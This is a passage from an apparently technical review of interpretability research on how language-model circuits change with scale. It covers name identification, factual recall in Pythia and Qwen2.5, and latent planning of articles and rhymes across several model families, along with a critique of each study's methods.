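| Parameters | Layers × heads per layer | Connections in the model | Share in the circuit | Connections in the circuit | Overlap between repeated searches |
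|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 6 × 8 | 1,324 | 30.9% | 410 | 79.5% |
| 160 million | 12 × 12 | 11,467 | 12.3% | 1,410 | 58.9% |
| 410 million | 24 × 16 | 80,581 | 4.4% | 3,550 | 44.6% |
| 1 billion | 16 × 8 | 10,009 | 9.1% | 910 | 47.8% |
| 1.4 billion | 24 × 16 | 80,581 | 2.8% | 2,260 | 38.5% |

The 1-billion model has a smaller circuit than the 410-million model because it has fewer layers and heads. The 410-million and 1.4-billion models have the same number of layers and heads, but the larger one has the smaller circuit. This comparison is from a different task, with circuit size measured in connections instead of components, but it shows that a circuit can shrink as parameters are added.

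The search method affects the count as well. Makou and colleagues tested a gradient-based search, the kind used in the Pythia study, on copying. In models above 160 million parameters, the circuits it found recovered 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while circuits of the same size found by their slower search recovered 79–99%. A gradient-based circuit may therefore need many more edges to recover the same accuracy.

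A larger circuit does not depend on more essential heads either. *Architecture, Not Scale* measured how many heads one must remove to destroy 80% of performance on name identification. In Pythia, the number was five at 160 million parameters, two at 1.4 billion and three at 6.9 billion. In Qwen2.5, it was one at every size.

### Many circuits from one model

Makou and colleagues repeated each search on fresh samples of the same kind of data. As the last column of the table shows, two searches tended to share fewer connections in larger models. At 1.4 billion parameters, the overlap was under 40%, even though the model and the task were the same. Circuits from models of different sizes could therefore differ just as much because of variation between searches alone.

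Makou and colleagues argue that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits. When they searched using one frequency band at a time, only 1–2% of the connections they found turned up in all three searches. Yet connections found on one band helped 81–97% as much on the other bands. A smaller replication on verb agreement, one of the four tasks in the Pythia study, gave similar results.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, reached a similar result on name identification in GPT-2. After finding one circuit, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. Each chose the right name every time when the researchers switched off the rest of the network. They conclude that the model has several mechanisms for the task.

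Their control test complicates that conclusion. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, no better than guessing, although the second circuit lost only the 96 edges it shared with the first. The second circuit therefore doesn't act as a spare inside the full network. Either the shared edges are crucial, or the rest of the network interferes with the second circuit.

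Circuits can also differ from prompt to prompt within one model. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups depending on whether the recipient's name came first or second in the opening clause. One name mover played the same role in both groups but received different signals in each. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the circuits formed a larger number of small groups that matched the wording of the prompts. A circuit for the whole task is thus an average over several variants, and a different mix of prompts could make two models look more or less alike.

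Chance in training adds further variation. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that differed from one another only in their random seed. To find the smallest set of heads that carries the answer, they tested all 16,384 combinations of each model's 14 most influential heads. For each combination, they replaced the heads' activations with those from another prompt and checked whether the model gave that prompt's answer. GPT-2 small needed three heads and each of the other models needed two, though all six did the task with at least 98.9% accuracy. With a stricter threshold of 95% success, the five models needed either two or three heads, depending on the seed. A difference of one head between a small model and a large one is therefore not evidence of an effect of size.

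### Other families of about the same size

The Pythia comparison held the model family fixed. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, instead compared three families at about a billion active parameters each. He chose heads by where they attend, removed each type in turn, and measured how this changed the share of prompts on which the model's top prediction was the right name.

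| Model | Correct before | Previous-token heads removed | S-inhibition heads removed | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 90.4% | −82 points | −33 points | +7 points |
| OLMo | 87.8% | +6 points | −32 points | −17 points |
| OLMoE | 58.6% | +26 points | +1 point | −18 points |

Each model depended most on a different type of head. If these results reflect different algorithms, the differences between model families are larger than any Tigges and colleagues found between sizes.

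Some of the differences may come from the method. Xu replaced each head's output with its average over the test prompts. Wang and colleagues avoided this kind of average because every test prompt contains a repeated name, so the average still carries information about the repetition. Backup heads could also hide the role of the name movers. In Pythia, removing the name movers alone helped slightly, but removing them together with the S-inhibition heads cut accuracy to 37.6% and made the model favour the wrong name. Removing previous-token heads may also damage the model in general, because they serve many purposes.

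Xu also reports that GPT-2 small can't do the task, preferring the right name only 57% of the time. Wang et al. and He et al. both found accuracy near 99%, so the low figure probably comes from Xu's set-up and shouldn't count as evidence that the ability first appears at a billion parameters.

*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) covers the widest range of sizes, with six models from GPT-2 small to a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. Schiffman looked for a small set of directions in a layer's activations that is necessary and sufficient for the task, rather than listing heads. Removing these directions should reduce performance to near chance, and keeping only them should preserve it. For name identification, all six models had such a set at two places in the network. A linear map connected the values at the first place to those at the second, and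 this map carried over from one model family to another.

This is the best evidence that the computation stays the same at a coarse level across a 250-fold range of model sizes. It doesn't show whether the same types of head produce the values in each model, so it's compatible with Xu's finding that the families rely on different heads.

### What easy tasks can and cannot show

Studying model behaviour over a wider range of text leads to a similar result. Michaelov and colleagues found the same phases of training at every model size, and also in two designs that are not transformers. They predicted the probabilities that models assign to words from three simple quantities: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding words, and how close it is in meaning to its context.

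Large models moved further through the phases, towards longer sequences, while small models kept relying on word frequency. The three quantities explained up to 98% of the variation early in training, but the fit later dropped most for the largest Pythia models, when they began to outperform the smaller ones on benchmarks. The common phases therefore describe the behaviour that simple statistics can explain, and the large models' advantage seems to lie mostly in behaviour that these statistics don't capture.

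The circuit comparisons have a similar limitation. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers only one family of models and only tasks that small models can already do. If a skill first appeared at 5 billion parameters, every model in their circuit search would have failed at it, and the study would have excluded the task. This selection is part of the reason the study found no critical scale for new abilities.

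The study could have detected a different kind of change, in which larger models replace a working method with a better one, but it found none for name identification. The small models already do about as well as the large ones on this task, so a better method could improve performance only slightly. The result is therefore weak evidence about tasks on which a crude method leaves room for improvement.

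Name identification may have a threshold just below the range of sizes that Tigges and colleagues compared. The 70-million-parameter Pythia model never learned the task, so they left it out of the algorithm scores, which therefore cover only models above any such threshold. The tests for each type of head don't require a model to solve the task, so researchers could run them on that model and on others with 70 to 160 million parameters. If one type of head were missing from these smaller models, the larger models would have gained a new part. If all the types were present but weak, the larger models would be running the same circuit more reliably.

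## Factual recall and a reported critical scale in Qwen2.5

Larger models know more facts than small ones, so the method for recalling facts may be more likely to change with size than the method for identifying names. A model can complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" only if it stored that fact during training. *Architecture, Not Scale*, which compares Pythia and Qwen2.5, reports a critical scale in Qwen2.5, meaning that the recall circuit changes abruptly between two model sizes. Judging that claim requires knowing how recall works and how attention differs between the two model families.

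### How a model recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treated a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as the Space Needle, its location and Seattle. They traced 1,000 facts through GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, using a form of denoising. They added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, so that the model tended to lose the answer, and then restored one internal state at a time to its original value. The effect of a state is

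effect = P(Seattle | noisy subject, state restored) − P(Seattle | noisy subject).

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at a single point, the last token of the subject in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring one MLP's output recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and output what the model has memorised about it, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

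They also rewrote the weights of one MLP so that the model placed the Space Needle in Paris. On a standard set of such edits, their method succeeded 99.8% of the time. This is limited evidence about where the model stores a fact, because later researchers also changed facts by editing other layers.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, identified three steps in how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J recall facts. For example, the models should complete the prompt "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". First, MLPs in the early layers add many attributes of Beats Music to the vector at the last token of its name. Information about the relation, "is owned by", then moves to the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the matching attribute, "Apple".

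To test the first step, they read the subject's vector as if it were a prediction of the next token. Close to half of its top 50 candidates appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off ten early MLP layers at the subject token cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%. To test the last step, they blocked the final token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, which lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Just before the heads extracted the answer, it ranked about 1,000th on average among the candidates in the subject's vector, so the heads do more than pass on an answer that is already prominent.

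### When attention heads share keys and values

Besides the queries and keys that determine where it attends, an attention head computes a value at each position, which is the information it brings back if it attends there. In standard attention, which Pythia uses, every head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, which Qwen2.5 uses, each head has its own queries but shares keys and values with the rest of its group:

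output of head i = softmax(Q(i) · K(s) / √d) · V(s), with s = ⌊i/r⌋.

Here Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, d is the length of each head's vectors, and r is the number of query heads in a group. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the brackets around i/r mean rounding down. Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters has 12 query heads per layer and two sets of keys and values, so heads 0 to 5 share one set and heads 6 to 11 share the other.

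Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) introduced grouped-query attention in *GQA* to make models faster. For each new token, a model has to load the keys and values of all the previous ones, and there are fewer to load when heads share them. In their largest model, the time to process an example fell from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, while the average score across tasks barely changed, from 47.2 to 47.1. According to *HydraHead* (2026), most modern large models use it. This matters for ablations because removing one shared set of keys and values disables every head in its group.

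### Removing the first attention layer

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Sohan Venkatesh compared Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. The factual test had 493 facts from ten areas, each with a one-token answer, such as "yen" for the currency of Japan. A model counted as knowing a fact if the answer was among its top three predictions. Venkatesh removed attention heads one at a time until accuracy had fallen by 80%, and separately removed all the heads in a single layer. The results for layer 0, the first layer, differ sharply between the smallest Qwen model and the two larger ones.

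| Qwen2.5 model | Layers | Query heads per layer | Shared sets per layer | Facts known | Accuracy lost without layer 0 attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 24 | 14 | 2 | 267 | 36.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 12 | 2 | 299 | 97.2% |
| 7 billion | 28 | 28 | 4 | 330 | 92.8% |

The most important attention head for recalling facts was in layer 4 of the smallest model and in layer 0 of the other two. Venkatesh calls this a discrete phase transition between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Because the difference is between finished models, in this report's terms it would be a critical scale and not a phase change.

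Name identification shifted in the same way. The head with the largest effect was in the last layer of the 0.5-billion model and in layer 0 of the two larger ones. Removing it reduced the logit difference by 90% in the largest model and by more than 100% in the other two, which then gave the wrong name a higher logit. In Pythia, the most important head was in a middle layer at each size, and removing it had less effect. On an induction test with random tokens, the Qwen models lost 80% of their performance after two to six heads were removed. The same loss took 22 and 28 heads in the two larger Pythia models.

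### How firm is the jump?

Each family has only three sizes. In Qwen2.5, one is below the reported threshold and two are above it, with a threefold gap in size across the threshold, so the change could be abrupt or gradual. The two models above the threshold also have 28 layers, while the one below has 24, so the change may follow depth or some other design choice. Each size has only one training run, so the difference could also be due to chance, though the fact that both larger models show the same pattern is some evidence against that.

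The reported results for the 0.5-billion model also conflict. Venkatesh writes that it needed eight removals to lose 80% of its accuracy, but the results table lists one removal for all three Qwen models, and another passage agrees with the table. If eight is correct, the circuit became much more concentrated as the model grew, whereas if one is correct, the smallest model already had a single bottleneck and only its location changed. Another result suggests eight is correct, because it would be odd for removing a single head to do more damage than removing all the attention in both layers 0 and 4, which left this model with 12.7% accuracy. The model knew 54% of the 493 facts, so if the 12.7% is also a share of all 493, as the other accuracies appear to be, the loss was 77%.

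Counting removals also makes the two families look more different than they are. One removal in Qwen2.5 disables a group of six or seven query heads, half of a layer's query heads in the two smaller models and a quarter in the largest. One removal in Pythia disables a single head out of the 12, 16 or 32 in a layer. For each Qwen model, the five heads listed as most important for name identification all belong to one group, so the list probably counts one removal five times.

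Pythia's results do not support the claim that size matters less than architecture, either. Venkatesh counted how many heads he had to remove to cut each model's accuracy to a fifth or less of its original level. On the facts that each model knew, the count fell from 135 at 160 million parameters to 36 at 1.4 billion and 4 at 6.9 billion. The smallest model has only 144 heads, so he had to remove nearly all of them. On the 84 facts that all three models knew, the counts were 135, 50 and 93, with no steady trend. The 6.9-billion-parameter model lost all its accuracy on the facts it knew when Venkatesh removed layer 16, so a single-layer bottleneck can also occur with standard attention.

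Venkatesh acknowledges that the study can't isolate the effect of attention design, because Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. The prompts differed too, since Pythia completed sentences while Qwen2.5 answered questions. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested factual recall in 17 models from several families. Recall in Qwen2.5 relied heavily on early attention layers, but most of the Llama 3 models, which also use grouped-query attention, relied mainly on early MLPs. They concluded that the type of attention cannot by itself explain the pattern. Their five Qwen2.5 models ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and they reported no break at a particular size.

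The induction results raise a more basic doubt about the measurements. Venkatesh found no working induction circuit in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, although Makou and colleagues traced a copying circuit in it and Tigges and colleagues found induction heads in its name-identification circuit. In Venkatesh's test, the model's loss was 7.7 worse than chance. If the unit is nats, the model gave the right token about 1/2,000 of the probability that a uniform guess would. A model without induction heads should do about as well as guessing, so a fault in the set-up seems more likely than a missing circuit. The same model's attention scores also show one head in layer 8 that attends strongly to the right token.

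The margins in name identification were small too. On average, the Pythia models made the right name only 1.3 to 1.7 times as likely as the wrong one. A small margin makes an 80% loss easier to reach and the ranking of heads noisier. Venkatesh also ranked the heads using just 20 sentences.

### What damage at layer 0 can show

Even if the measurements are right and removing attention in layer 0 destroys recall above some model size, that doesn't show that the model recalls the fact in layer 0. Every later layer reads layer 0's output, so damaging it can disable a circuit in a later layer.

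Later layers may depend on the first layer to assemble the subject's name. According to *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), the first attention layer gathers the tokens of a name into one representation at the last token, which the MLPs then use to look up stored facts. Without that step, the MLPs would receive "Curie" with no sign that "Marie" came before it. The first layer also prepares the tokens outside the subject. When Geva and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL's later attention layers the raw vectors of those tokens in place of the processed ones, the heads extracted the answer on about 5% of prompts. With vectors that had passed through only the first layer, the heads extracted it on 59%.

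Choe and colleagues have evidence both for and against this explanation. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, they restored the subject's representation and then held part of a layer in its corrupted state. Holding the most important MLP layer this way removed 84% of the benefit, compared with 8% for the most important attention layer, which suggests the MLPs still do the lookup. However, when they switched off five consecutive layers of one type at the last subject token, early attention mattered a great deal in Qwen2.5. They think information can get around a single blocked attention layer by other routes. They also repeated the restoration test on 100 facts whose subjects were single tokens. Early attention still had a stronger effect in Qwen2.5 than in the GPT models, so joining the tokens of a name is not the whole explanation.

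The controls in *Architecture, Not Scale* leave open whether the recall algorithm changes with scale. Removing a random head in a middle layer didn't harm name identification, so not every removal causes damage. But layer 0 was the bottleneck for both factual recall and name identification in the two larger Qwen models, and tasks that need such different information are more likely to share general preparation than a store of facts. If so, the models above 0.5 billion parameters may rely more on early preparation but still recall facts by the same steps, which would be a change in components and not in the algorithm.

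### What a controlled test would need

To isolate the effect of attention design, researchers would have to train matched models with standard and grouped-query attention, using the same text, tokenizer and training recipe. They would also have to remove the same share of a layer's attention in both designs. To locate a critical scale, they would need perhaps six model sizes between 0.3 and 3 billion parameters, with several random seeds at each, and would have to vary depth and width separately.

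Ainslie and colleagues describe a way to get matched pairs with less training. They start from a trained model with standard attention, average the key and value matrices within each group, and continue training for 5% of the original number of steps. This worked for T5, whose models have a different layout from Pythia and Qwen2.5. Because a converted model inherits the original's circuits, the method could be used to test whether sharing concentrates an existing circuit, but not which circuit a model would develop from scratch.

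Activation patching could distinguish recall from preparation at layer 0. Researchers could run the prompt "The capital of France is" but replace the output of layer 0's attention with its output on "The capital of Japan is". If the answer changes to Tokyo, that output carries information about the country. If the answer stays Paris, even though the model loses that answer when the layer is removed, the layer supplies something both prompts need. Researchers could also measure how much the same removal harms the prediction of ordinary text, because removing a general bottleneck should harm predictions of all kinds.

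### The circuit forms before the facts

Zucchet and colleagues instead studied how recall changes during training. They trained small transformers on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as birthplace, university and employer. Each attribute could be phrased in 25 ways. They tested each model on phrasings it had not seen for a given person, so it couldn't succeed by remembering sentences.

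The model learned in three stages. It soon learned which answers were possible, for instance that a birthplace is one of 800 cities. Its loss then plateaued at the level of an ideal model that knows these possibilities but nothing about any individual. Finally, it began to learn facts about particular people. The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people.

To find out what happened during the plateau, the researchers saved snapshots of one model, then restarted training from the original weights while forcing the new model to use one snapshot's attention patterns throughout. Patterns from later in the plateau led to faster learning, and patterns from after it eliminated the plateau. Patterns from the first 500 to 1,000 steps were worse than those of an untrained network, because early on the model attends to words that show the type of attribute and neglects the name.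 Zucchet and colleagues argue that the plateau lasts until attention connects the name to the answer, and that before then the training signal from a wrong answer spreads over irrelevant tokens and barely reaches the MLPs that should store the fact.

The circuit and the facts can therefore change separately. When the researchers continued training on new people, the model quickly forgot much of what it knew about the old ones, but its attention patterns stayed stable. A simple MLP with no attention showed the same forgetting, which suggests that the forgetting happens in the stored associations. A larger model could likewise know more facts because it stores more associations, while using the same circuit. That would be a quantitative change.

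The three stages appeared in models with 44, 163 and 400 million parameters, and the length of the plateau depended more on the data than on model size. For example, the plateau was shorter when some people appeared in the data more often than others. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that an ability that seems to emerge with size may result from the longer training that larger models receive. Venkatesh tested only finished models, so the differences within Qwen2.5 could also reflect how far each model got in training. But Zucchet and colleagues' models are all smaller than the smallest Qwen model, so their results don't rule out a change at around a billion parameters.

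### Does a change of geometry mean a change of algorithm?

*The Geometry of Thought* also reports a restructuring with scale, but in the shape of a model's representations rather than in its heads. Samuel Anderson recorded the final-layer vectors of Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters as they reasoned through problems in law, science, mathematics and programming. One measure was the number of independent directions that account for 95% of the variation between prompts. For law, this number fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger one. For science it barely changed (237 and 235), and for mathematics it was 501 in both. Anderson calls the change in law "crystallisation" and interprets it as a different way of reasoning.

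The measurements are less clear than the terminology suggests. Anderson calculated this number from the vector at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The value is 501 in three of the eight conditions, apparently because the analysis was limited to 500 directions. If so, the true value for law at 8 billion parameters could be higher than 501, and mathematics could have changed even though its measured value did not. The same measure within single responses also seems to have a limit, since dividing the values between prompts by Anderson's reported ratios gives 51 in four of the eight conditions. The reported tenfold "untangling" of legal reasoning depends on one of these values. Programming had only 164 problems, so its count could not exceed 163, which makes comparisons between subjects unreliable.

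Even a correct measurement of geometry can't identify an algorithm. Suppose a layer's vectors vary equally along 100 directions, so 95 directions are needed to reach 95% of the variance. If one direction's variance becomes 2,000 times as large, that direction alone is enough, and the count falls from 95 to 1. The vectors still contain the same information, and a later layer could undo the stretch.

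Geometry can still suggest what to ablate, and a set of directions that appears only in a larger model would be a good candidate. If removing it changed the answers in a specific way, that would be evidence about the algorithm. Schiffman used this approach for name identification. Anderson made no such interventions and lists that as a limitation of the study, along with having only two model sizes. The closest Anderson came to a functional test was training a small network to predict the vector at the end of a response from the vectors at its start. A decoder trained on the predicted vectors answered 63.6% of legal questions correctly, about ten percentage points better than the baselines. But Anderson ran that test on the 8-billion-parameter model, in which legal reasoning had not yet crystallised.

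## Planning a word ahead in larger models

Sometimes a later word determines an earlier one. English speakers choose "an" over "a" because of the word that follows, and a poet chooses the words of a line to lead to its rhyme. A model that writes one token at a time therefore needs some information about the later word before it writes the earlier one. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for this information in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that only the largest used it consistently. Planning is therefore a good candidate for an algorithm that small models lack.

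### What counts as planning

Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning by two conditions. First, the model must have an internal representation of a word or concept that causes it to write that word at least two tokens later, which they call forward planning. Second, the same representation must cause the model to write text that prepares for the word, which they call backward planning. The plan is latent because it exists only in the activations, unlike a plan that a model writes out before it answers.

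A model completing "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may represent Austin as soon as it has read "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This is forward planning. Backward planning would also require the representation to make the model write "is", which is unlikely because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

These conditions exclude some weaker evidence. Earlier studies trained probes to predict a model's later output from its activations, but a probe could also do this for a model counting 0, 2, 4, 6, which takes no planning. Hanna and Ameisen repeated one such study, in which models continue a story by introducing an animal. A probe identified the coming animal fairly well in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. But when the researchers replaced the activations at the end of the prompt with those from a story that led to a different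 animal, models switched to that animal less than 10% of the time.

### Transcoders and feature circuits

A whole MLP is too coarse a unit for finding the representation of a single word, and its neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Hanna and Ameisen therefore used transcoders. A transcoder is a second network that researchers train to imitate one MLP. It receives the same input and predicts the same output, but in between it uses a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero on any given input:

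z = f(W₁h + b₁), and MLP output ≈ W₂z + b₂.

Here h is the vector that enters the MLP, W and b are learned weights, and f turns negative values into zero. Each entry of z is a feature, and these transcoders have 163,840 features per layer. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts where it is most active and the tokens whose scores it raises.

A feature circuit shows how features affect one another on a single prompt. To build one, researchers replace each MLP with its transcoder and add an error term for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. They also freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling steps at their values on that prompt. Everything that remains is linear, so they can calculate exactly how much each feature adds to every later feature and to the score of each possible next token. These contributions are the circuit's edges. The method misses any feature that works by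 changing where a head attends, because the attention patterns are frozen.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

One of Hanna and Ameisen's prompts gives a worked example about a biologist, then ends "Someone who handles financial records is". The 14-billion-parameter model continues with "an". In its feature circuit, features for "accountant" are already active at "is". They activate features that raise the score of "an", so the noun influences the article before the model has written either.

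The test set had 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 353 of which needed "a". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so Hanna and Ameisen measured recall separately for each article, meaning how often the model chose that article when it was the correct one. Recall of "a" was above 0.8 at every model size, but recall of "an" depended strongly on size.

| Parameters | Recall of "an" | Planning features active when "an" is right |
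|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Zero: the models always chose "a" | Very few |
| 4 and 8 billion | Intermediate, rising smoothly | Many when the model succeeded, far fewer when it failed |
| 14 billion | Above 0.8 | Many in both cases |

Not knowing the noun doesn't explain why the small models failed. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article, models above 4 billion parameters gave the expected noun more than 80% of the time, and smaller ones did so moderately often. The evidence is clearer in a second task, which asked models to complete sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the answer 1 requires "is". The small models calculated the number correctly but wrote "are" before it, as in "there are 1 dog".

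On this second task, the 4-billion model scored just below chance when the correct word was "is", and the 8-billion model scored perfectly. Models therefore succeed at different sizes on two very similar tasks. On a third task, which required "el" or "la" before a Spanish noun, no model's recall of "la" exceeded 0.6, and the models had few planning features. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen3's limited Spanish may be responsible.

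### Testing whether the features matter

A feature for "accountant" could be active at "is" without affecting the article. To test whether such features do affect it, Hanna and Ameisen first had to identify planning features. They counted a feature as one if it was active at the last token of the prompt and either raised the score of the planned word or had that word in at least five of its ten most activating texts.

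They then set the planning features to zero where a model had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. Removing the features made models worse at choosing "an", and amplifying them made models much better at it, including the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a". This makes sense if models favour the more common article by default and need the planning features only to override it. Amplifying the same number of randomly chosen active features did not improve performance.

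Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether the "accountant" feature raises the score of "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. They repeated both interventions while freezing all the other features, so that only direct effects could reach the output. The effects were much weaker, and amplification hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence must therefore pass through later features, such as those that raise the scores of articles.

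One could also object that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word and isn't planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "there is 1 dog". They also tested ten Chinese sentences in which the noun determines the measure word before it, much as "bread" calls for "loaf of" in English. When they swapped the planning features of one sentence for those of another, the measure word changed to match in about 20% of cases in the smallest model and 52% in the best case, and the rate generally rose with model size. Ten sentences are too few to locate a threshold, but the result shows that the mechanism isn't limited to English articles.

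### Rhyming couplets

An article comes just before its noun, but a model writing a rhyme may need to choose the rhyming word six or eight tokens ahead. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 opening lines and asked for a second line that rhymed. Larger models produced exact rhymes more often, reaching about 60% at 14 billion parameters.

The larger models use a circuit that needs little planning. They write most of the second line without much influence from the rhyme. As the line nears its end, features that detect this cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line. These heads bring forward features for the first line's final sound, such as "-ayed", which raise the scores of rhyming words.

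To test whether the sound features act as a plan, the researchers changed them at the end of the first line. They multiplied the original rhyme's features by −3, added those of a different rhyme at seven times their usual strength, and let the model write the second line. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models ended the line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is good evidence of forward planning, since the models produced an exact rhyme only about 60% of the time when their features were left alone.

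The evidence for backward planning was much weaker. If a model builds its line towards a new rhyme, the line it writes when steered towards that rhyme should make the rhyme easier to reach. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the steered one, then asked the model to finish each while steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often from both, even though steering had changed the middle of the line in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models by more than random variation in sampling would.

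Some of the larger models' circuits contained shorter plans. For example, a feature that raises the score of "night" was sometimes active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers amplified such features in the middle of unrelated children's stories, the models sometimes changed the preceding words to fit, as in "had a recurring dream". Larger models did this more often, but even at 14 billion parameters, only about 10% of the outputs contained the intended word, remained coherent and adapted the text before it.

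### Planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The couplet experiment follows an earlier one on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model whose parameter count is not public. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it answered "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

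In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues injected features for "rabbit" or "green" and found that the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. One of the altered lines describes a meadow's "verdant green", so the model had found wording that suited the new ending. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model does not always plan. They also describe their examples as success cases, and their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

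Haiku and the Qwen3 models differ in much more than size, so comparing them can't show that size produces backward planning. Lindsey and colleagues compared sizes more directly in the paper's section on languages. They asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese and found that largely the same features represented smallness and oppositeness in all three. Then they took paragraphs with their translations and measured what share of the features active on either version were active on both. In the middle layers, this overlap was well above that for unrelated paragraphs.

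Haiku's features overlapped more between languages than a smaller model's did, especially between languages with different alphabets. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a summary of the same research, Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that the smaller model did. A small model may therefore represent some concepts separately in each language, while a large one uses a single representation. That would change the circuit's parts, though its steps could stay the same. The comparison covers only two model sizes, so it can't show whether the change is abrupt.

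The measure has held up to one check. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reported that the overlap rises with the length of the text, so features active for irrelevant reasons might have been inflating it. But between a paragraph and its translation, the overlap was higher for the last sentences than for the first, while between unrelated paragraphs it was lower. This suggests that the measure reflects meaning, which a model can represent more fully once it has read more.

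### Later tests on larger open models

Hanna and Ameisen studied circuits in models of up to 14 billion parameters. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested rhyming in three model families, up to 70 billion parameters, using probes and activation patching instead of transcoders. They trained the probes to predict the rhyming word from activations at the line break. In the largest model of every family, activations at the line break contained clearly more information about the rhyme than those at the first token of the new line, and the gap generally grew with model size.

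They then tested whether the models used this information. They ran each model on a first line ending in, say, "fright", and replaced its activations at one token with those from the same line ending in "fear". The table gives the share of second lines that rhymed with the substitute word when the activations were replaced at every layer at once.

| Model | Parameters | Patching the rhyme word | Patching the line break |
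|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

A model can score high in the third column without planning. Patching the rhyme word at every layer is close to changing the word itself, so a model that only attended back to that word near the end of the second line would also score high. The last column is more informative because the line break has no sound of its own. Only the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model depended on the line break. In that model, the influence moved from the rhyme word to the line break around layer 30, and five attention heads carried most of it. When Ma and Rui patched only the route through these heads, 57% of the lines changed rhyme, compared with 63% when they replaced the whole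 residual stream at the best single layer.

The jump from 0% to 67% within one family is the most abrupt change between sizes in any of the planning studies. The finding comes from five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples each, and one training run per size. Ma and Rui measured only the rhyme, so their result concerns only forward planning.

Other results make size alone an unlikely explanation. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) steered 23 models from four families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, by adding the average difference between activations on lines with two different rhymes. Steering at the line break worked well in only two sizes of model, the 27-billion Gemma 3 and the 9-billion Gemma 2. So the 9-billion Gemma 2 depends on the line break, while the 12-billion Gemma 3 and a 70-billion Llama do not.

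Maar and colleagues also disagree with Hanna and Ameisen about small models. They report both kinds of planning in models with 1 billion parameters or more, though it was weaker in the smaller ones. In one test they removed the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. Every model restored the original rhyme more often than chance, so the wording of the second line must have favoured it. Hanna and Ameisen instead compared the two versions while still steering, which could hide a weak effect of the wording.

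In another test, Maar and colleagues steered models towards a different answer to a question, for instance from a noun that takes "an" to one that takes "a", and the article changed to match in all 23 models. This is an easier test than choosing the right article unaided. A steering vector may also promote the article directly, a possibility that Hanna and Ameisen's direct-effect test addresses.

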